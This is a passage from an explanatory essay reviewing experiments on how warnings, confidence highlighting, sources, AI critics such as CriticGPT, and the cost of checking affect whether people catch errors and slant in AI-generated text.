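The warning had a small effect on whether people noticed errors. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 82% of the others. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%. The AI made errors for everyone who used it, so these figures can't show how often people would report errors when there were none. The closest measure is the last column of the table, which shows that warned people did not start rejecting good advice. The pictures were easy to classify, though,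 so people could see when the advice was good. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

Many people noticed errors and copied them anyway. In the first experiment, the group with no information copied the most errors, even though its estimate of the AI's error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true 17%. In the third experiment, about 19% of the unwarned group did not report noticing any errors. Even if those people copied every error, they would account for only 19 of the 35 percentage points, so people who said they had noticed errors must account for the rest.

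These results look much better than those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whose warnings about a slanted writing assistant did not reduce its influence. The difference is probably that the pictures had right answers. Participants had practised without the AI and received feedback on their first attempts, so they knew how to classify a picture themselves. A warning only had to make them look. Someone who knows that a writing assistant is biased has no such way to check a true argument against the death penalty, and writing the argument down may change their opinion even if they distrust the assistant. These explanations are conjecture, since no experiment has varied these features one at a time, but a precise error rate can't be the main reason, because the general warning in the second experiment didn't include one. The third experiment suggests that the gap between the two sets of results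 may be smaller than it looks.

### Warnings that the model takes the other side

A warning can also name the side that a model supposedly favours. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. All held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without deceiving people or inventing evidence.

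Before the conversation, a control group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group saw a stronger version of that message, with accurate information about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

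On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 with the milder party warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The milder warning cut persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28%, both significantly more than the general notice did. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. The warned participants stayed engaged in the conversation, and those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more.

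Both party warnings also made people more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Democrats read that it leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, but the model had the same instructions in every group. The increase therefore reflects a greater readiness to report bias rather than better detection.

The model was arguing truthfully for expert consensus, so to the extent that the consensus is right, that readiness led the warned participants to keep more of their mistaken beliefs. The same warning would have been useful if the model had been arguing for a falsehood. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test that case, so their experiment can't show whether warned people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just harder to persuade.

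It is not clear why these warnings worked when those about the writing assistant did not. Perhaps naming a political opponent gave people a motive to argue, and the chat let them do so. A writer who declines a suggestion has no such motive and no way to argue back.

### Highlighting, sources and labels

Highlighting can direct a reader's doubt to particular statements, whereas a warning at the start applies to every sentence equally. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) first ran an experiment without highlighting. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. Participants used either ordinary web search or a tool based on GPT-3.5.

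The two groups chose about equally well when the tool's information was right, and those with the tool were faster. But for one car in the last pair, the tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier car look smaller, and people relied too much on the wrong figure. The figure was real but measured something slightly different from what people needed, which is typical of errors that are hard to catch.

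In a second experiment, some users saw statements colour-coded by the model's confidence in them. Spatharioti and colleagues report that the colours helped users spot the wrong information substantially more often and make more accurate decisions. Most other measures did not change. The warnings did not consistently improve both error detection and decisions.

Highlighting raises fewer false alarms when a model's confidence closely matches its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that the two match fairly well but far from perfectly, so some correct statements will be marked with a warning colour. Errors that a model repeats with confidence will not be marked, and readers may trust unmarked text more than they would if nothing were highlighted. Highlighting is also unlikely to help with slant, because a model can have high confidence in every statement in a one-sided summary and can't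 highlight what it left out.

Sources help once a reader has a doubt and wants to settle it. In the experiments for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. This is valuable because suspicion alone would have reduced reliance on both. The paper also found that people respond to inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign of unreliability. A reader can use that sign without knowing the subject, but only if the error produces a contradiction.

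Sources can help only if they are good, and in most cases only if readers open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* notes that broken links and junk pages presumably don't help. They may even do harm if readers take the presence of a link as a sign of quality, as some chatbot users did with advertising links.

A label on a news source could show readers who runs the site, which a link alone does not. Labels on chatbot advertising often went unnoticed or had little effect, but labels on news outlets might work better because people already have opinions about some outlets. A label would still not show what the outlet had left out.

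### AI critics

A critic can help even a reader who has no doubts about a text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), researchers at OpenAI asked paid labellers to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

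In some of the summaries, a person had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to detect. Labellers working alone found 27% of these flaws, and those with the critic found 45%. Labellers with the critic took about as long as those without it, apart from the time they spent writing down the additional flaws.

Labellers made more complaints per summary with the critic than without it, and the summary's writer considered a similar share of them valid (71% with the critic, 73% without). Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the published averages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. On summaries written by a model, labellers with the critic reported a fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without it, and gave lower ratings. None of these figures measures how often labellers reported faults in sound summaries.

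Most of the critic's comments were about things the summary had left out. In an example from the training data, a story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve", but the summary places it in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game. People and claim-by-claim checkers both tend to miss such omissions. A critic that has the original passage can find them by comparing the two texts. Given the reporter's notes on Tarnford's free buses, it might well flag that the summary didn't mention the overspend.

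OpenAI then trained a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in the language, reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also raised many more trivial complaints and reported bugs that didn't exist.

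Teams of a programmer and the AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They invented fewer bugs than the critic did, but more than programmers working alone. The programmers often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms, while the critic found most of the bugs. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers sometimes made mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic had invented.

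McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its comment agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a critic, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. In roughly three out of four of those cases, the reviewer did not think the problem justified a much lower rating.

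A later OpenAI system tries to complain less. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that can search a whole project and run the code. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The reviewer should mention a problem only if this sum is positive:

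benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take 30 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than 37.5% sure that the bug is real. By this standard, a source checker whose warnings are right 40% of the time would be barely worth using, because each warning would save only one minute on average.

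According to Trębacz and colleagues, programmers changed their code after 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code that OpenAI's coding model had written. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a change does not prove that the comment was right. The reviewer and the coding model are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may miss the same errors. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this and have not seen the reviewer become less effective, but they say there is no clean way to measure it. They also warn that teams may treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee, which would be automation bias toward the reviewer.

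Slant would be harder for AI critics to catch than errors in code. OpenAI says CriticGPT did not address errors spread across many parts of an answer, and slant is often spread that way. Readers also can't check a critic's claim of slant by running a test.

### Knowledge of AI and of the subject

Most of the evidence for education, an often-proposed remedy, is correlational. Fisher and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI were influenced less by partisan chatbots, but the study did not assign that knowledge at random. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but their experience was not randomly assigned either. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people with more trust in medical AI copied more of its errors. However, they reported their trust after the task, so copying the AI may also have affected their trust.

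Subject knowledge surely helps people notice errors. McAleese and colleagues attribute programmers' poor results partly to gaps in their knowledge, but more to how short the reviews were. Knowledge seems to protect people less against influence. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the effect of the warnings did not detectably vary with how much people said they knew about the topic, though self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge.

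The randomised evidence on training is limited. Training helped the BMJ's peer reviewers only slightly, and the trial with Pakistani doctors had no untrained group. A useful experiment would train a random half of a group, then show everyone both sound and faulty text.

### The cost of checking

A reader who does everything right will still leave most claims unchecked. Checking makes sense only when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

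chance the claim is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

The professionals in Niwa and colleagues' research cost about $7.50 per claim. Suppose a check at this price reveals an error 80% of the time. Apart from the $7.50, the figures in this table are invented to show how each change affects the decision.

| Situation | Chance the claim is wrong | Cost of checking | Checking pays if the error would cost more than |
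|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary claim | 5% | $7.50 | $187.50 |
| The same claim from a better model | 1% | $7.50 | $937.50 |
| A claim with a reliable warning colour | 40% | $7.50 | $23.44 |
| An ordinary claim with a link to the exact passage | 5% | $0.50 | $12.50 |

By this calculation, checking is worth the effort for a doctor choosing a dose but not for someone settling a bet about the number of countries in NATO. Highlighting helps by showing readers which few claims are worth checking, and links help by making the checking easier. A general warning does neither, so while it can correct readers who underestimated the risk, it gives those who already knew the risk no new reason to check any particular sentence.

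As models improve, it becomes rational for readers to check less. If an error in a claim would cost $500 and the chance of one falls from 5% to 1%, the expected loss from not checking falls from $25 to $5. A reader can then reasonably stop checking such claims. The remaining errors will go unnoticed, but the reader is still better off overall.

Skipping a check can make sense for the reader but still burden other people. When a lawyer files a citation without checking it, the other side and the court have to check it instead. Fines put some of that burden back on the lawyer, which makes checking worthwhile in cases where it otherwise would not be.

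Individual readers have even less reason to check for slant. A small lean in one answer does a reader little harm, and detecting it may take hundreds of answers. The total harm across millions of readers could be large, but none of them would gain enough from checking to justify the work. A newspaper, a regulator or the developer can run one set of paired prompts for all of them.
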